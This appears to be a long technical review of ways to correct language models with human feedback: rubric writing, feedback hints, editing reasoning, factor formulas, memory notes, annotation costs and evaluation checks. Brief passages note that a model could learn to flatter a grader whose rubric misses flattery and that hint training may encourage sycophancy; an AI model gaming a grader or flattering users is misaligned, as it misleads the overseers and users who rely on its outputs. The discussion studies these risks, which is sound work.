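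They didn't train a model with these rubrics. Training would be a harder test because experts comment only on faults they have seen. If none of the old drafts contained flattery, the rubric won't cover it, and a model could learn to flatter the grader. Shan and Shao describe methods that revise the rubric as the model changes, but warn that the criteria can then drift from their original purpose. New expert comments, as in Ye and Benton's loop, would partly protect against this.

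### Writing a rubric with help

If there are no old comments, someone has to write the rubric from scratch. In *iRULER*, Bai, Muller and colleagues (2026) built a program that helps people do this. The user describes the task and adds criteria, and GPT-4.1 can suggest more criteria or describe each level of quality. The program then grades the rubric on whether its criteria fit the task, its levels are distinct, and its wording is specific. The user can click on a grade to see why it isn't higher and ask for an improved rubric.

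iRULER uses levels instead of yes-or-no criteria. For example, suppose four criteria have weights of 25, 20, 30 and 25, and a text reaches levels 3, 2, 3 and 3 out of 5. Its overall score is (25 × 3 + 20 × 2 + 30 × 3 + 25 × 3) / 5 = 56 out of 100.

In a user study, 36 people each wrote two rubrics, one for social media adverts and one for student speeches. A third of them used iRULER, a third saw grades without explanations, and a third got an overall score and a general comment. The last two groups could also ask a chatbot for suggestions. The average final grades were 86.3 with iRULER, 79.7 with unexplained grades and 78.4 with a general comment. The three groups took about the same amount of time.

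A language model assigned these grades, using the same three criteria that iRULER had shown its users. That gave the users' rubrics an advantage, but they also scored about six points higher when the model graded without those criteria. A more serious problem is that users could adopt a complete suggested rubric with one click. The study doesn't show how much of the final text users wrote themselves, or whether it matched their own standards any better.

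Another 48 people used the same three kinds of feedback to revise student essays with a ready-made rubric. The essays improved by 30.8 points with iRULER, 23.8 with unexplained grades and 16.2 with a general comment. On this measure, iRULER's lead was statistically reliable only over the general comment. Two writing tutors scored 96 of the essays, and their total scores agreed closely with the model's (κ = 0.88). Nobody ran a similar check on the model's grades for rubrics.

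Bai and colleagues also watched six people write a rubric, apply it to a text and then revise it. The participants went back to their rubrics about twice on average. One found that the criterion for organisation was also picking up grammar mistakes, and narrowed it. This kind of fault is easy to miss until the program applies the rubric, so a developer should try a rubric on several answers before training on it.

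Some participants found the process tiring. One complained of having to judge the rubric and the essay at the same time. Others disliked how much text the suggestions added, and one had to shorten the result afterwards. Developers could divide the work by having one expert write the rubric and another compare its grades with their own judgement on a few answers.

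## Correcting a model's reasoning without retraining it

Retraining a model on people's comments changes it for everyone, but some corrections should apply only to one user, such as a preference for shorter answers, or only for a limited time, such as a company rule that expires at the end of the month. Urgent corrections can't wait for a training run, and people who use a model through another company's website or API usually can't change its parameters. In these cases, the correction has to go into the text the model reads or into a separate program that makes the final decision. The model itself doesn't change, so the mistake can return once the correction is removed.

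Suppose a credit union uses a language model to advise on loans, and a self-employed roofer applies in February. The model's reasoning is that the roofer's income has halved since September, so the work is unstable and the credit union should not make the loan. The loan officer knows that roofers earn less every winter. The table shows four ways to correct the model's reasoning.

| Procedure | What the loan officer does | What produces the new advice | What the correction affects |
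|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | Writes "Roofers earn less every winter. Compare with last February." | The model, reading its old reasoning and then the reply | This conversation |
| Edit the reasoning | Replaces the step about unstable work with a comparison to last February | The model, continuing from the corrected reasoning | This application |
| Edit the factors | Changes "stable employment" from no to yes, or changes how much it counts | A formula that recalculates the chance of approval | This application, or all of them if the weight changes |
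| Store the correction | Has the model save a note about seasonal trades | The model, reading the note with the next application | Later applications for which the model opens the note |

### Telling the model what went wrong

Replying to the model with feedback is the easiest method because every chatbot allows it, but it often fails on hard problems. In the Google DeepMind study *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 and three Gemini 2.5 models difficult problems in mathematics, programming and logic. After a wrong answer, a second model that could see the solution or the results of software tests gave a hint without revealing the answer, and the first model tried again. Further rounds helped, but many problems remained unsolved. GPT-5 gained more from the hints than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even on a mathematics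 test where their initial scores were almost equal. These were leading models in 2025, and newer ones may do better.

In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to work out how the solution to an equation behaves at large values. The hint identified the false assumption that the solution becomes small. The model considered the hint but gave the same formula again. After a more detailed hint, it repeated the formula without any reasoning.

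*Feedback Friction* (2025) describes a similar limit. Models received feedback from another model that had nearly complete correct answers, but their accuracy levelled off below what they could have reached by using all the feedback. Making their outputs more random and telling them to rule out answers they had already tried both helped, but accuracy still fell short of that level.

Replies are more useful for ordinary faults. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested 1,000 naturalistic cases as well as the planted errors described earlier. A large model resolved 89% of these cases with feedback and 70% without it, while a small model resolved 53% with feedback and 26% without it.

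It also matters how specific the reply is. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) compared detailed feedback with a message that only told the model it was wrong and asked it to try again. The models translated plain-language requirements into signal temporal logic, a formal notation for how something should behave over time. Detailed feedback raised accuracy by 9.6 to 26.5 percentage points more than the bare message, with the largest differences in two small models. The loan officer should therefore mention last February's income, not just object to the advice.

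Replies may fail partly because the mistake stays in the conversation, where the model can copy it. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) measured this in six small models that call software tools. After a call failed, every model became more likely to write exactly the same call again, even with the error message in view. When the models always chose the most likely next token, they produced that exact call in 19% of cases, compared with 0% before the failure. Most of the effect came from having the call in the text, whatever the error message was. A tool call is short and easy to copy, so the effect may be weaker for a long argument in a large model.

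### Training a model to use replies

Developers can train a model to use corrections better, so that later corrections can be made in the conversation without retraining. Klissarov and colleagues did this with the same hints. The model earned a reward of 1 if it solved the problem within a fixed number of rounds and 0 otherwise, so using the hints well increased its reward. After training on mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly matched the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on a hard mathematics test with hints.

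The improvement carried over to other subjects. The table shows scores on abstract puzzles, competitive programming and language puzzles when the model had hints. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewarded only the first answer.

| Task | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Training with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI) | 20.5 | 20.5 | 23.6 |
| Programming (Codeforces) | 33.3 | 32.8 | 37.0 |
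| Language puzzles (Linguini) | 42.0 | 42.4 | 56.0 |

The average gain was seven points, but it was twice that on the language puzzles and much smaller on the other two. Ten further tasks, including poker and maze navigation, were tested without hints. Their average score rose by about five points, although the score for code editing fell.

The hints always came from a model that had privileged information, whereas a user can be wrong. If the loan officer is mistaken about roofers, a model that rejects the correction is more useful than one that accepts it. Klissarov and colleagues say their training may encourage sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users regardless of the facts, but they didn't test this. Evaluations of models trained this way should include some wrong hints.

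### Editing the written reasoning

A person can remove a faulty step from a model's reasoning instead of arguing with it. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) introduces an interface that divides the reasoning into steps, each with its own goal, assumptions and result. The user clicks on a faulty step and writes a comment. The model keeps the steps up to that point and uses the comment to rewrite the rest. On mathematics problems, the model was as accurate with this format as with ordinary written reasoning, and users rated the new format as more useful and easier to use.

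Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Interaction*, let people edit a model's reasoning directly, as in a document with tracked changes. They report that this corrected errors over 25% more successfully than conversation and used about 40% fewer tokens on science and mathematics problems. The software highlights the edited passage and removes most of the text after it. In early tests, the model still sometimes repeated its old, wrong continuation because the revised text was too close to the original, so the researchers had another model paraphrase the revision.

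### How Co-FactChecker applies an expert's comments

*Co-FactChecker* (Sahnan, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) combines written comments with direct edits. The system checks public claims, many of which are partly true. It searches for evidence, writes out its reasoning, and chooses a verdict, such as "mostly false", from a fact-checking organisation's list. An expert then comments on the reasoning in ordinary language.

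A small language model, the editor, responds to each expert comment by removing a reasoning step, rewriting one, or adding a sentence of guidance at the end. For rewrites and guidance, the editor proposes several versions and a reward model picks the best. The software then deletes the old verdict and the marker that ends the reasoning, so the main model continues from the edited text as if it had written that text itself. The expert can comment again on the result.

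For the roofer, the officer might comment that winter income is always low in this trade. The editor would replace the step where the work was judged unstable, and the main model would continue from the revised step and generate new advice.

### Does a faulty step do harm while it stays in view?

Sahnan and colleagues give a mathematical argument for editing. A conversation can only add text, so the faulty step is still there when the model reads the reply. An edit can delete it. Let L be the lowest expected error the model could reach with the faulty step gone, and let β be the extra error caused by keeping it in view. Then:

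expected error after any reply ≥ L + β

expected error after the best edit ≤ L

If β is greater than zero, the best edit beats any reply, however informative. The argument assumes that editing and conversation face the same limit on how much of the expert's comment they can use, so editing gets no advantage from using more of it.

The more important assumption is that β is greater than zero whenever the faulty step still influences the answer. This comes close to assuming the conclusion. One can measure the influence by deleting the step and checking whether the verdict changes, but influence isn't necessarily harmful. Once the officer has explained the mistake, the old step might serve as a warning and improve the new advice. The repeated tool calls suggest that leaving an error in the context often does harm, at least in small models, but they don't show that it always does.

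The argument also compares the best possible edit with the best possible reply, but a real editor can misread a comment. It assumes the verdict depends on the written reasoning, which isn't always true. It also doesn't apply if the software discards the old reasoning and answer before the model reads the reply. A user can get the same effect by starting a new conversation and putting the correction in the first message. Sahnan and colleagues didn't compare editing with this simple alternative.

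### What the tests of Co-FactChecker found

Most of the evidence comes from simulated feedback, in which GPT-4o-mini read a professional fact-check of each claim and used it to comment on the system's reasoning. The table shows F1 scores (0 to 1) for the verdicts on 172 claims that were neither fully true nor fully false.

| Model | No feedback | Replies | Edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
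| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Olmo-32B Think | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| GLM 5.2 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.41 |

Edits did better than replies with every model, but by only 0.02 for the last two. For the main 32-billion-parameter model, the lead was 0.04 (95% interval −0.001 to 0.14). On a second collection of 987 claims, it was again 0.04 (interval −0.04 to 0.12). Either lead could be due to chance. Edits had a clearer advantage over no feedback, at 0.09 and 0.11, although the scores remained low for a system whose simulated expert could see the right verdict.

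Another result casts doubt on the explanation. In one version, the editor could only add guidance at the end, leaving the faulty steps in place. If those steps were the main problem, this version should have done about as badly as conversation. It scored 0.31 on the ambiguous claims and 0.26 on the larger collection. Full editing scored 0.32 and 0.28, and replies scored 0.28 and 0.24. At least half of the small lead seems to come from something other than removing the error, perhaps from having the model continue one line of reasoning instead of starting a new turn. Asking the model in conversation to edit its own reasoning worked worse than an ordinary reply.

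Two professional fact-checkers and three researchers also tried both methods, giving three rounds of feedback with each. They preferred editing overall and found it less work, partly because they could read the whole argument in one place. In conversation, the model sometimes stopped addressing the claim it was supposed to check.

Editing also caused problems. One participant took a couple of rounds to realise that the text was changing in place. In another case, the editor misunderstood a comment and made the wrong change, and the participant found it hard to correct the reasoning afterwards. An interface should therefore show each proposed edit before applying it and offer an undo button. Participants rated the usefulness of working with such a model at 3.3 out of 5, where 3 meant "It has potential".

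### Turning a decision into weighted factors

The advice about the roofer depends largely on one judgement, whether the work is stable. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *IDEA*, move such judgements out of the prose and into a formula. A language model first describes 20 situations that would lead to a given outcome, then condenses them into yes-or-no factors such as "stable employment". Next, it rates up to 256 combinations of factors on a seven-step scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". Software fits a formula to the ratings:

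chance of approval = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

z = starting value + weights of the factors present + adjustments for pairs of factors

Nobody knows in advance what number the model's "likely" stands for, so the software estimates the numbers for such phrases and the formula's weights together. It starts with published estimates for each phrase, fits the weights, and then moves the numbers closer to the formula's predictions. It repeats the last two steps until little changes.

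For each new application, the language model decides only which factors are present. If the application doesn't specify some factors, the model fills them in plausibly 50 times, and the software averages the results.

In He and colleagues' credit example, stable employment has a weight of 1.82, acceptable debt 1.67 and a positive credit history 1.43. If employment is stable and debt is acceptable, z rises by a further 0.62. Suppose the starting value is −4, and the roofer has acceptable debt and a positive credit history. The model has marked the roofer's employment as unstable, so z is −4 + 1.67 + 1.43 = −0.90, and the chance of approval is 29%.

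If the officer changes "stable employment" to yes for this application, z rises by 1.82 + 0.62 to 1.54 and the chance becomes 82%. Removing the factor instead, which IDEA does by setting its weight and pair adjustments to zero, would leave the roofer at 29%, because the factor was adding nothing to the roofer's z. An otherwise identical applicant with a steady job would fall from 82% to 29%.

The developer would also have to raise the starting value to avoid making the formula stricter for everyone. When He and colleagues change the relative importance of two factors, they keep the average z constant across all combinations. Applying that rule here would raise the starting value by 1.065 and give both applicants a 54% chance. A similar adjustment may explain why removing credit history raises an applicant's chance from 21.6% to 52.3% in the researchers' own illustration.

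Editing the formula is more dependable than giving instructions. Telling language models to ignore a factor reduced its influence by only 6% to 43%, while editing the formula in IDEA reduced it by 100%, which follows directly from the arithmetic. But the language model still reads the whole application when it judges the other factors, so a bad credit history could make it more likely to mark employment as unstable.

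Using the formula, IDEA averaged 78.6% accuracy on five datasets with Qwen-3-32B, compared with 73.2% when the same model estimated the probability directly. IDEA's main weakness is that it can't weigh factors missing from its list. Three credit analysts came up with nine factors. The language model found seven, including six of the analysts' nine, but missed others such as the applicant's existing relationship with the bank. Adding the missing factors raised accuracy by 2.3 points.

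### Were the expert edits really three times as effective?

He and colleagues took 100 cases that IDEA had got wrong, 20 from each dataset. Experts removed factors they considered irrelevant and added ones they thought were missing, which fixed 38 cases. The researchers also gave equivalent advice in words to a language model that reasoned step by step, and this fixed 12 of the same 100 cases.

The choice of cases makes the comparison hard to interpret. IDEA started with no correct answers, so the edits couldn't lower its score. Each decision also had only two possible outcomes, so any edit that reversed it counted as a fix, even if the expert's reason was wrong. Testing random edits would have shown how many fixes to expect by chance.

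The researchers didn't select the 100 cases based on the other model's mistakes. That model was right about 68% of the time in the main tests, so it probably answered some of the 100 cases correctly before getting advice. He et al. don't report how many. If it was wrong in only 50, the 12 fixes would be 24% of the errors it could correct. The experts also based their advice on IDEA's factors, so it may not have addressed the other model's mistakes.

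A fairer test would count how many decisions are fixed in cases that both systems got wrong, and how many become wrong in cases that both got right. The second count matters because removing a factor can change every decision that uses the formula. The existing result shows that experts can reverse many of IDEA's wrong decisions with simple edits, but it doesn't show that editing is three times as effective as advice in words.

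### Saving feedback as notes

If the officer corrects only the roofer's application, the model may make the same mistake with a gardener's the next day. In *Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool*, Gallego (2026) has the model respond to feedback by writing a general lesson in a new text file or updating an existing one. Before the next task, the model looks through the file names and reads the files that seem relevant. People can also read and correct these files.

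Gallego tested this on five kinds of writing task, each with its own rubric, which the models with notes couldn't see. A language model used the rubric to score and comment on each answer. After two rounds of feedback, the models with notes did as well as or better than models that saw the rubric and revised every answer. Rereading a note also takes less computation than revising each answer.

In a longer test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked through 12 tasks of different kinds in random order and built up eight files. On the last task of each kind, it averaged 0.78 with notes and feedback, compared with 0.52 without either. This was a favourable test because the feedback and the scores came from the same rubric, so the model only had to reconstruct that rubric from the comments. Feedback from real users would be less consistent. Finding the right file by name may also become difficult with thousands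 of files.

A stored correction can also affect cases it wasn't meant for. If the note tells the model to ignore recent drops in income, the model might approve a loan for someone who has just lost a permanent job. A better note would limit the exception to seasonal trades and tell the model to compare income for the same month in different years. It would also give the reason, so that someone can later decide whether it still applies.

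### When people edit the instructions

People can also edit a standing description of the task. This is like editing a training rubric, except that the new text takes effect the next time the model reads it, and the developer can restore the old version immediately.

*Distilling Examples into Task Instructions* (Rotman, Kopilov and colleagues, 2026) tested this with transcripts of business sales calls. The task was to decide whether a short passage mentioned a given topic, for example the customer's problems or the people who would decide on the purchase. For each of five topics, Claude Sonnet 3.7 read 25 labelled passages and wrote two kinds of instructions, a prose description and a list of criteria. Five annotators then edited both, and the model used each version to classify new passages. The table shows average F1 on a scale from 0 to 100.

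| Instructions | Criteria | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the model | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| Edited by annotator 1 | 80.6 | 81.8 |
| Edited by annotator 2 | 75.6 | 79.8 |
| Edited by annotator 3 | 79.5 | 80.9 |
| Edited by annotator 4 | 80.3 | 80.5 |
| Edited by annotator 5 | 77.9 | 80.8 |

The edits raised the average score by just under one point for both kinds of instructions. Descriptions were safer to edit, since four of the five annotators improved them and the fifth left the score almost unchanged. Rotman and colleagues suggest that criteria are riskier to edit because a change to one can more easily conflict with another or leave out a borderline case.

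The results for the customer's problems show how much the wording of the criteria can matter. The model's own criteria scored 73.2. Annotator 1 cut a requirement that the problem directly affect the customer's ability to make a purchasing decision and broadened other narrow phrases, and the score rose to 83.0. Annotator 2 mostly replaced words with near-synonyms, such as "struggles" for "challenges", and the score fell to 71.9.

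The annotators could change anything in the instructions, so the experiment tests general editing rather than the correction of a particular mistake. With 200 test passages per topic, a difference of one or two points could also be chance. But annotator 1's most successful edit changed which passages counted, while annotator 2's mostly changed the style. Someone who edits instructions should name a case where the new wording would change the model's decision, then test both versions on that case and on some that the model already got right with the old wording.

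## What the human effort costs

The corrections described so far range from a single click to a page of comments. To compare them fairly, a developer needs to know how much human effort each one takes and how much it improves the model.

### Working out the cost

The basic sum is:

cost = items × people per item × (minutes per item / 60) × hourly pay + training + checking + interface work

The cost of human feedback depends on how many people judge each item, which is easy to forget. Bansal and colleagues compared ratings with rankings using 500 pairs and 1,000 single responses. Four workers judged each one, for a total of 6,000 judgements. The workers were paid $18 an hour, and the total spent was $1,000. If all of that went on wages, each judgement took about 33 seconds and cost about 17 cents on average.

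The other costs matter most in small projects. Annotators need instructions and practice, and somebody has to check their work and set up the software. Waiting can also be expensive, because the developer pays for annotators' idle time unless they have something else to do. In the user experiments in Druck, Settles and McCallum's *Active Learning by Labeling Features*, people worked in two-minute rounds, and retraining the model after each round took three to six minutes.

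Total cost says little without the result, so the more useful figure is:

cost per unit of improvement = total cost / (score after correction − score before)

Few studies report the cost of human effort, but one can estimate it from the experiment on marked passages by CH-Wang and colleagues. The table gives estimated costs if people annotated 277 pairs of responses for each method and earned $18 an hour. Gains are in Elo points, based on human judgments.

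| | Comparisons only | Marked passages, stepwise rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Time per pair | 419 seconds | 455 seconds |
| Total time | 32 hours | 35 hours |
| Wages | $580 | $630 |
| Gain over the untrained model | 82 points | 251 points |
| Wages per point | $7.08 | $2.51 |

On these figures, marking passages costs a little over a third as much per point. But the 95% interval for the 251-point gain runs from 71 to 305 points, so a point could have cost between $2.07 and $8.88. Some of the gain may also come from letting the model rewrite its answers, which needs no human marks.

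### What ten hours buys

The next table divides ten hours by the measured time per item. The pay is again an assumed $18 an hour.

| Feedback | Time per item | Items in ten hours | Wages per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting word scores in XMD | 60 seconds | 600 sentences | $0.30 |
| Marking important words from scratch | 110 seconds | 327 sentences | $0.55 |
| Comparing two responses and marking passages | 455 seconds | 79 pairs | $2.28 |
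| Comparing two responses only | 419 seconds | 86 pairs | $2.10 |

These totals assume that people spend all ten hours annotating. If training and checking take two of those hours, the totals fall to 480 and 262 sentences, and to 63 and 69 pairs. If two people annotate every item, those reduced totals halve.

Marking passages is a fairly easy choice for long answers, because it means giving up seven comparisons out of 86 and the likely gain is much larger. The 273 extra sentences from XMD are harder to value, because Lee and colleagues timed only two students and didn't check whether the faster annotations were as good.

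### Do reasons take longer than labels?

Stating one's reasons can add considerable work, although CH-Wang and colleagues cite an older experiment as evidence that it adds little. In that experiment, reported in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko, 2007), four people judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. On other reviews, they also highlighted the phrases that supported their verdict. For the same amount of text, judging and highlighting took 1.6, 1.9, 2.4 and 4.5 times as long as judging alone.

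The highlighting added between 34 seconds and 2.4 minutes to a typical review. CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators needed 36 extra seconds, about the same as the two quickest people here. That was an increase of only 9% because comparing two long responses already took seven minutes, while some people could judge a film review in half a minute. A developer who wants to add reasons to a quick labelling task should therefore expect it to take at least twice as long.

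Asking people for the label and the reasons together takes less time than asking for them separately. All four people were faster this way, by between 4% and 38%.

Zaidan and colleagues used the highlights to make altered copies of each review, deleting one highlighted phrase from each copy. They then trained a classifier to be less confident in its prediction for the copies than for the original. With 1,600 reviews, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. However, this compares equal numbers of reviews, not equal annotation time. Annotators who also highlighted phrases would have covered half as many reviews or fewer in the same hours.

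Judging single words is much quicker than labelling documents. In *Active Learning with Feedback on Both Features and Instances*, Raghavan, Madani and Jones (2006) found that people took an average of 2.8 seconds to decide whether a word or short phrase was useful for recognising a topic, and 14.3 seconds to label a document. People also judged words fairly well, finding 65% of the 20 most useful ones, compared with 38% for a classifier trained on 50 labelled documents. One participant with no background in finance kept confusing reports of company earnings with reports of acquisitions, but still recognised 14 of the 20 most useful words for earnings.

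Quick judgements can still add up to a slow correction. Raghavan and colleagues used answers people had given earlier to simulate a program that asked for one document label and ten word judgements per round. Ten words take 28 seconds, so a round lasts up to three times as long as labelling the document alone. They compared the methods after equal numbers of documents. The table compares the results for word judgements with those for labels that would have taken about the same time. The scores are F1, from 0 to 1.

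| Topic | 7 documents (1.7 minutes) | 7 documents and up to 70 words (up to 5 minutes) | 22 documents (5.2 minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball or hockey | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Cars or motorcycles | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Company earnings | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Middle East politics | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Hurricane Mitch | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.08 |

For four of the five topics, judging more documents would have been a slightly better use of the time than judging words. For Hurricane Mitch, though, word judgements made an enormous difference, probably because a person can name the obvious words at once, while a program that picks documents may take a long time to find a few about one particular storm.

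A later experiment with real users was more favourable to labelling words. In *Closing the Loop*, Settles (2011) gave five members of his research group six minutes to train a classifier on each of three collections of texts. Labelling a word took them 3.2 seconds and labelling a document 10.8 seconds. In 13 of 15 trials, users got better results when they could label both than when they could label only documents. The program listed suggested words in a column for each category for users to click, and it also learned from unlabelled documents. Users mostly labelled words for the first three minutes, then switched mostly to documents, perhaps because they had run out of obvious words. That seems a sensible way to divide limited time.

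### What expert time costs

Medical criteria need doctors, unlike simpler tasks such as recognising words about baseball, which crowd workers can do. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 80 of HealthBench's medical conversations, with their physician-written criteria, to Japan's health system. The budget was about 860,000 yen for roughly 80 hours of physicians' work, or about an hour and 10,750 yen per conversation (about $72, assuming 150 yen to the dollar). With about 13 criteria per conversation, that allowed just under five minutes per criterion, even though a language model had written the first draft.

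HealthBench itself took far more work. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a similar test in Chinese, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations. If each conversation took an hour at the Japanese rate, the work would have cost about $360,000. The hour and the rate are both assumptions, and the hour is probably too low because these physicians weren't adapting existing criteria.

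Checking an automatic grader can also take a lot of expert time. Physicians supplied another 60,896 grades on 29,511 responses, and *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) describes these grades as the data for testing HealthBench's automatic grader. A developer who budgets only for writing the criteria could run out of money before learning whether the grader applies them properly.

Written comments, by contrast, are expensive because training needs so many of them. In their smallest runs with a fine-tuned grader, Ye and Benton started with 3,000 comments from a language model that stood in for the expert. If a human expert needed ten minutes per comment (about four to read a 1,000-word story and six to write), the first batch would take 500 hours, or more than twelve weeks of full-time work. At $72 an hour, it would cost $36,000. Each update of the grader needs another 1,500 comments, which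 would add 250 hours and $18,000.

Training directly on the expert's scores used around 100,000 graded answers. At ten minutes each, grading them would take one person about eight years, so even a batch of comments that takes a long time to write saves a lot of time.

Rubrics also needed about 3,000 graded answers on the story task, but experts wouldn't have to write comments on all of them. Most served only to choose between rubrics and to check whether the model had got worse, and a score is enough for both. If a quarter of the answers needed a ten-minute comment and the rest a five-minute score, the total would fall from 500 hours to about 310. However, rubrics recovered less than half as much of the possible gain on stories as the smallest version of fine-tuning did.

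### Choosing which items people see

One way to save effort is to show people only the items the model should learn most from. Druck and colleagues tested this on two tasks: finding details such as the rent and contact number in apartment adverts, and finding details such as the author and title in research references. They simulated ten minutes of work, allowing 4 seconds to label a word, 2 seconds to skip one and 0.7 seconds for each token when labelling whole texts. The table shows the percentage of tokens that the resulting models labelled correctly.

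| What the simulated person labelled | Apartment adverts | References |
|---|---|---|
| Random texts | 53.6 | 81.1 |
| Texts about which the model was least certain | 57.9 | 83.2 |
| Random words | 64.8 | 83.7 |
| The most frequent words | 71.6 | 79.8 |
| Words chosen by uncertainty and frequency | 74.6 | 88.1 |

Choosing words well raised accuracy by ten points on the adverts and four on the references, with no extra human time. But choosing the most frequent words, which helped a lot with the adverts, was four points less accurate than random choice on the references.

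The simulated person always answered correctly, and real people might find the chosen items harder. Settles's users set aside more documents as too ambiguous when software chose them (5.9 per trial) than when the documents were random (2.5). But they labelled the chosen documents slightly faster (10.0 seconds against 12.3) and made fewer mistakes. Items chosen for one model may also suit the next one less well, and Settles notes that attempts to reuse such data had produced mixed results.

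Ye and Benton's grader got no better when the expert commented on the hardest answers instead of random ones. Quality differed more between two rubrics written from the same answers than between the averages for different ways of choosing answers. The expert also had to grade a pool of about 100 answers to find the ones on which the expert and the grader disagreed most, so choosing them saved little effort. It makes more sense to have a model write several rubrics from the same random answers and keep the best.

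### Letting a model draft what people check

People often work faster when they correct a draft than when they start from nothing. In XMD, working from the model's own word scores cut the time per sentence by 45%. With StepFun's tool, correcting the first wrong word took about half as long as editing the finished response. But people may also approve bad drafts, as the professional translators did when they accepted some of the fake error marks.

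Hisada and colleagues tried to guard against this with a second review. GPT-5.5 searched for Japanese medical sources and drafted a local version of each criterion. Physicians then accepted the draft for 80.7% of criteria, kept a plain machine translation for 14.5% and wrote a new version for 4.4%. Two other physicians reviewed the results without knowing where each criterion had come from.

| Source of the criterion | Share that at least one reviewer wanted to change |
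|---|---|
| Model's draft | 5.0% |
| Physician's own version | 6.7% |
| Plain machine translation | 14.1% |

The accepted drafts therefore seem about as good as the criteria physicians wrote themselves. But physicians wrote only 45, and these were probably the difficult ones. The reviewers might also have missed the same plausible mistakes as the first physician. No group wrote the criteria without drafts, so nobody knows how much time the drafts saved.

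Skipping the adaptation would have taken even less work. Hisada and colleagues graded the same answers with the plain translation and with the final version. For the criteria whose wording had changed, the verdict differed in 17.7% of cases, compared with 7.3% when they repeated the grading. The overall ranking of 18 language models stayed much the same, so plain translation may be good enough for choosing a model. It is riskier as a training reward, because the model would be trained on every wrong verdict.

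### Replacing people with a model

Replacing human reviewers with a model saves the most human effort. *Does the Citation Matter?* used GPT-4.1 to check 3,474 of Google's AI-written search summaries against 41,180 criteria. A physician who spent half a minute on each criterion would need 343 hours to do the same work.

Bansal and colleagues' experiment allows a direct cost comparison, though only at 2023 prices. GPT-3.5-Turbo made about 71,000 judgements for $750, or roughly one cent each, while human judgements cost 17 cents each. GPT-4 was 20 times as expensive as GPT-3.5-Turbo, so each of its judgements would have cost 21 cents, more than they paid people.

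The measured loss of quality was small. On pairs of responses, GPT-3.5-Turbo agreed with the majority of three people 60.5% of the time, compared with 62.7% for a fourth person. On the seven-point scale, the model's ratings were closer than the fourth person's to the average of the other three, differing by 0.9 points instead of 1.08. However, GPT-3.5-Turbo gave most responses a 5 or a 6. Ratings near the middle of the usual range are rarely far from the average, so the smaller error doesn't show that the model can tell a good response from a mediocre one.

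A model's agreement with people is also an incomplete test, because a model repeats its mistakes. If one annotator in twenty likes flowery prose, the others mostly outvote that person, but a model that favours it will skew all 71,000 judgements the same way, and training will reinforce flowery prose. The scores from Ye and Benton's original story grader correlated with the expert's, but training against it produced only 8% of the possible gain.

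Newer models don't necessarily solve this problem. GPT-6, for instance, tried to correct most of the responses that StepFun's annotators had approved. People are also an imperfect standard. The physicians in Hisada and colleagues' study agreed on only 75.6% of their judgements about whether an answer met a criterion, so a model that disagrees with one physician may still be right.

A developer who replaces most of the annotators should budget for human checks during training. Each of Ye and Benton's checks covered 100 new answers, which would take one person a little over eight hours at an assumed five minutes per score.

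## Checking whether a correction worked

A better score on the ordinary test is weak evidence that a correction worked, because the test data may contain the same false pattern as the training data, or the score may have risen for an unrelated reason. A developer needs five checks, starting with the most basic ones, which take the least effort.

| Check | How to run it | Failure it catches |
|---|---|---|
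| The targeted behaviour changed | Compare the old and new models on fresh cases of the fault | Word scores or rewards changed, but the model behaves as before |
| It changed on data from other sources | Repeat the comparison on texts collected elsewhere | The fix works only on texts like the training data |
| Nothing else changed | Test cases the correction shouldn't affect, and general abilities | The correction spreads too far or damages other skills |
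| The gain exceeds that from plain labelling | Spend the same hours on labels and train a second model | The detailed feedback wasn't worth the effort |
| The change lasts | Repeat the first three checks after the next round of training | Later training undoes the correction |

The developer should collect the test cases before the correction starts and keep them from the people giving feedback.

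### The fault itself, then other sources

For the first check, the original and corrected models should judge the same cases. Suppose a hate-speech classifier wrongly flags 40 of 200 harmless posts that name a religious group, and the corrected version flags 22 of the same 200. The correction may have fixed 20 errors and introduced 2, or fixed 38 and introduced 20. In the second case, the classifier has mostly exchanged one set of mistakes for another, which the totals alone don't show.

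The second check matters because results on the training source can look the same whether or not a correction helped. Joshi and colleagues saw this when they compared ways of penalising word scores.

Joshi and colleagues also used contrast sets, in which people make small edits to a text that change its correct label. A classifier is consistent on a text if it labels both the original and every edited version correctly. With gradient-based scores and the absolute loss, consistency on film reviews rose from 73.9% to 81.5%. Results were less encouraging on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The squared loss raised accuracy on the edited pairs from 43.7% to 52.0%, but consistency stayed between 16% and 17%, so the classifier had not become better at telling edited pairs from the originals.

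### The scope of one instruction

The third check covers overgeneralisation, where a correction takes effect in situations it was not meant for. The best example of how to test for this is in *RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024), which studied corrections that a user gives in a single sentence. In one example, the user wants code without explanation in answer to specific Python coding questions. The researchers tested such an instruction on three kinds of prompt.

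| Kind of prompt | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| In scope | "How can I implement backprop in Python?" | Only code |
| Near scope | "Is Python or Julia more popular for NLP?" | Same as before the correction |
| Out of scope | "When did the Haitian revolution begin?" | Same as before the correction |

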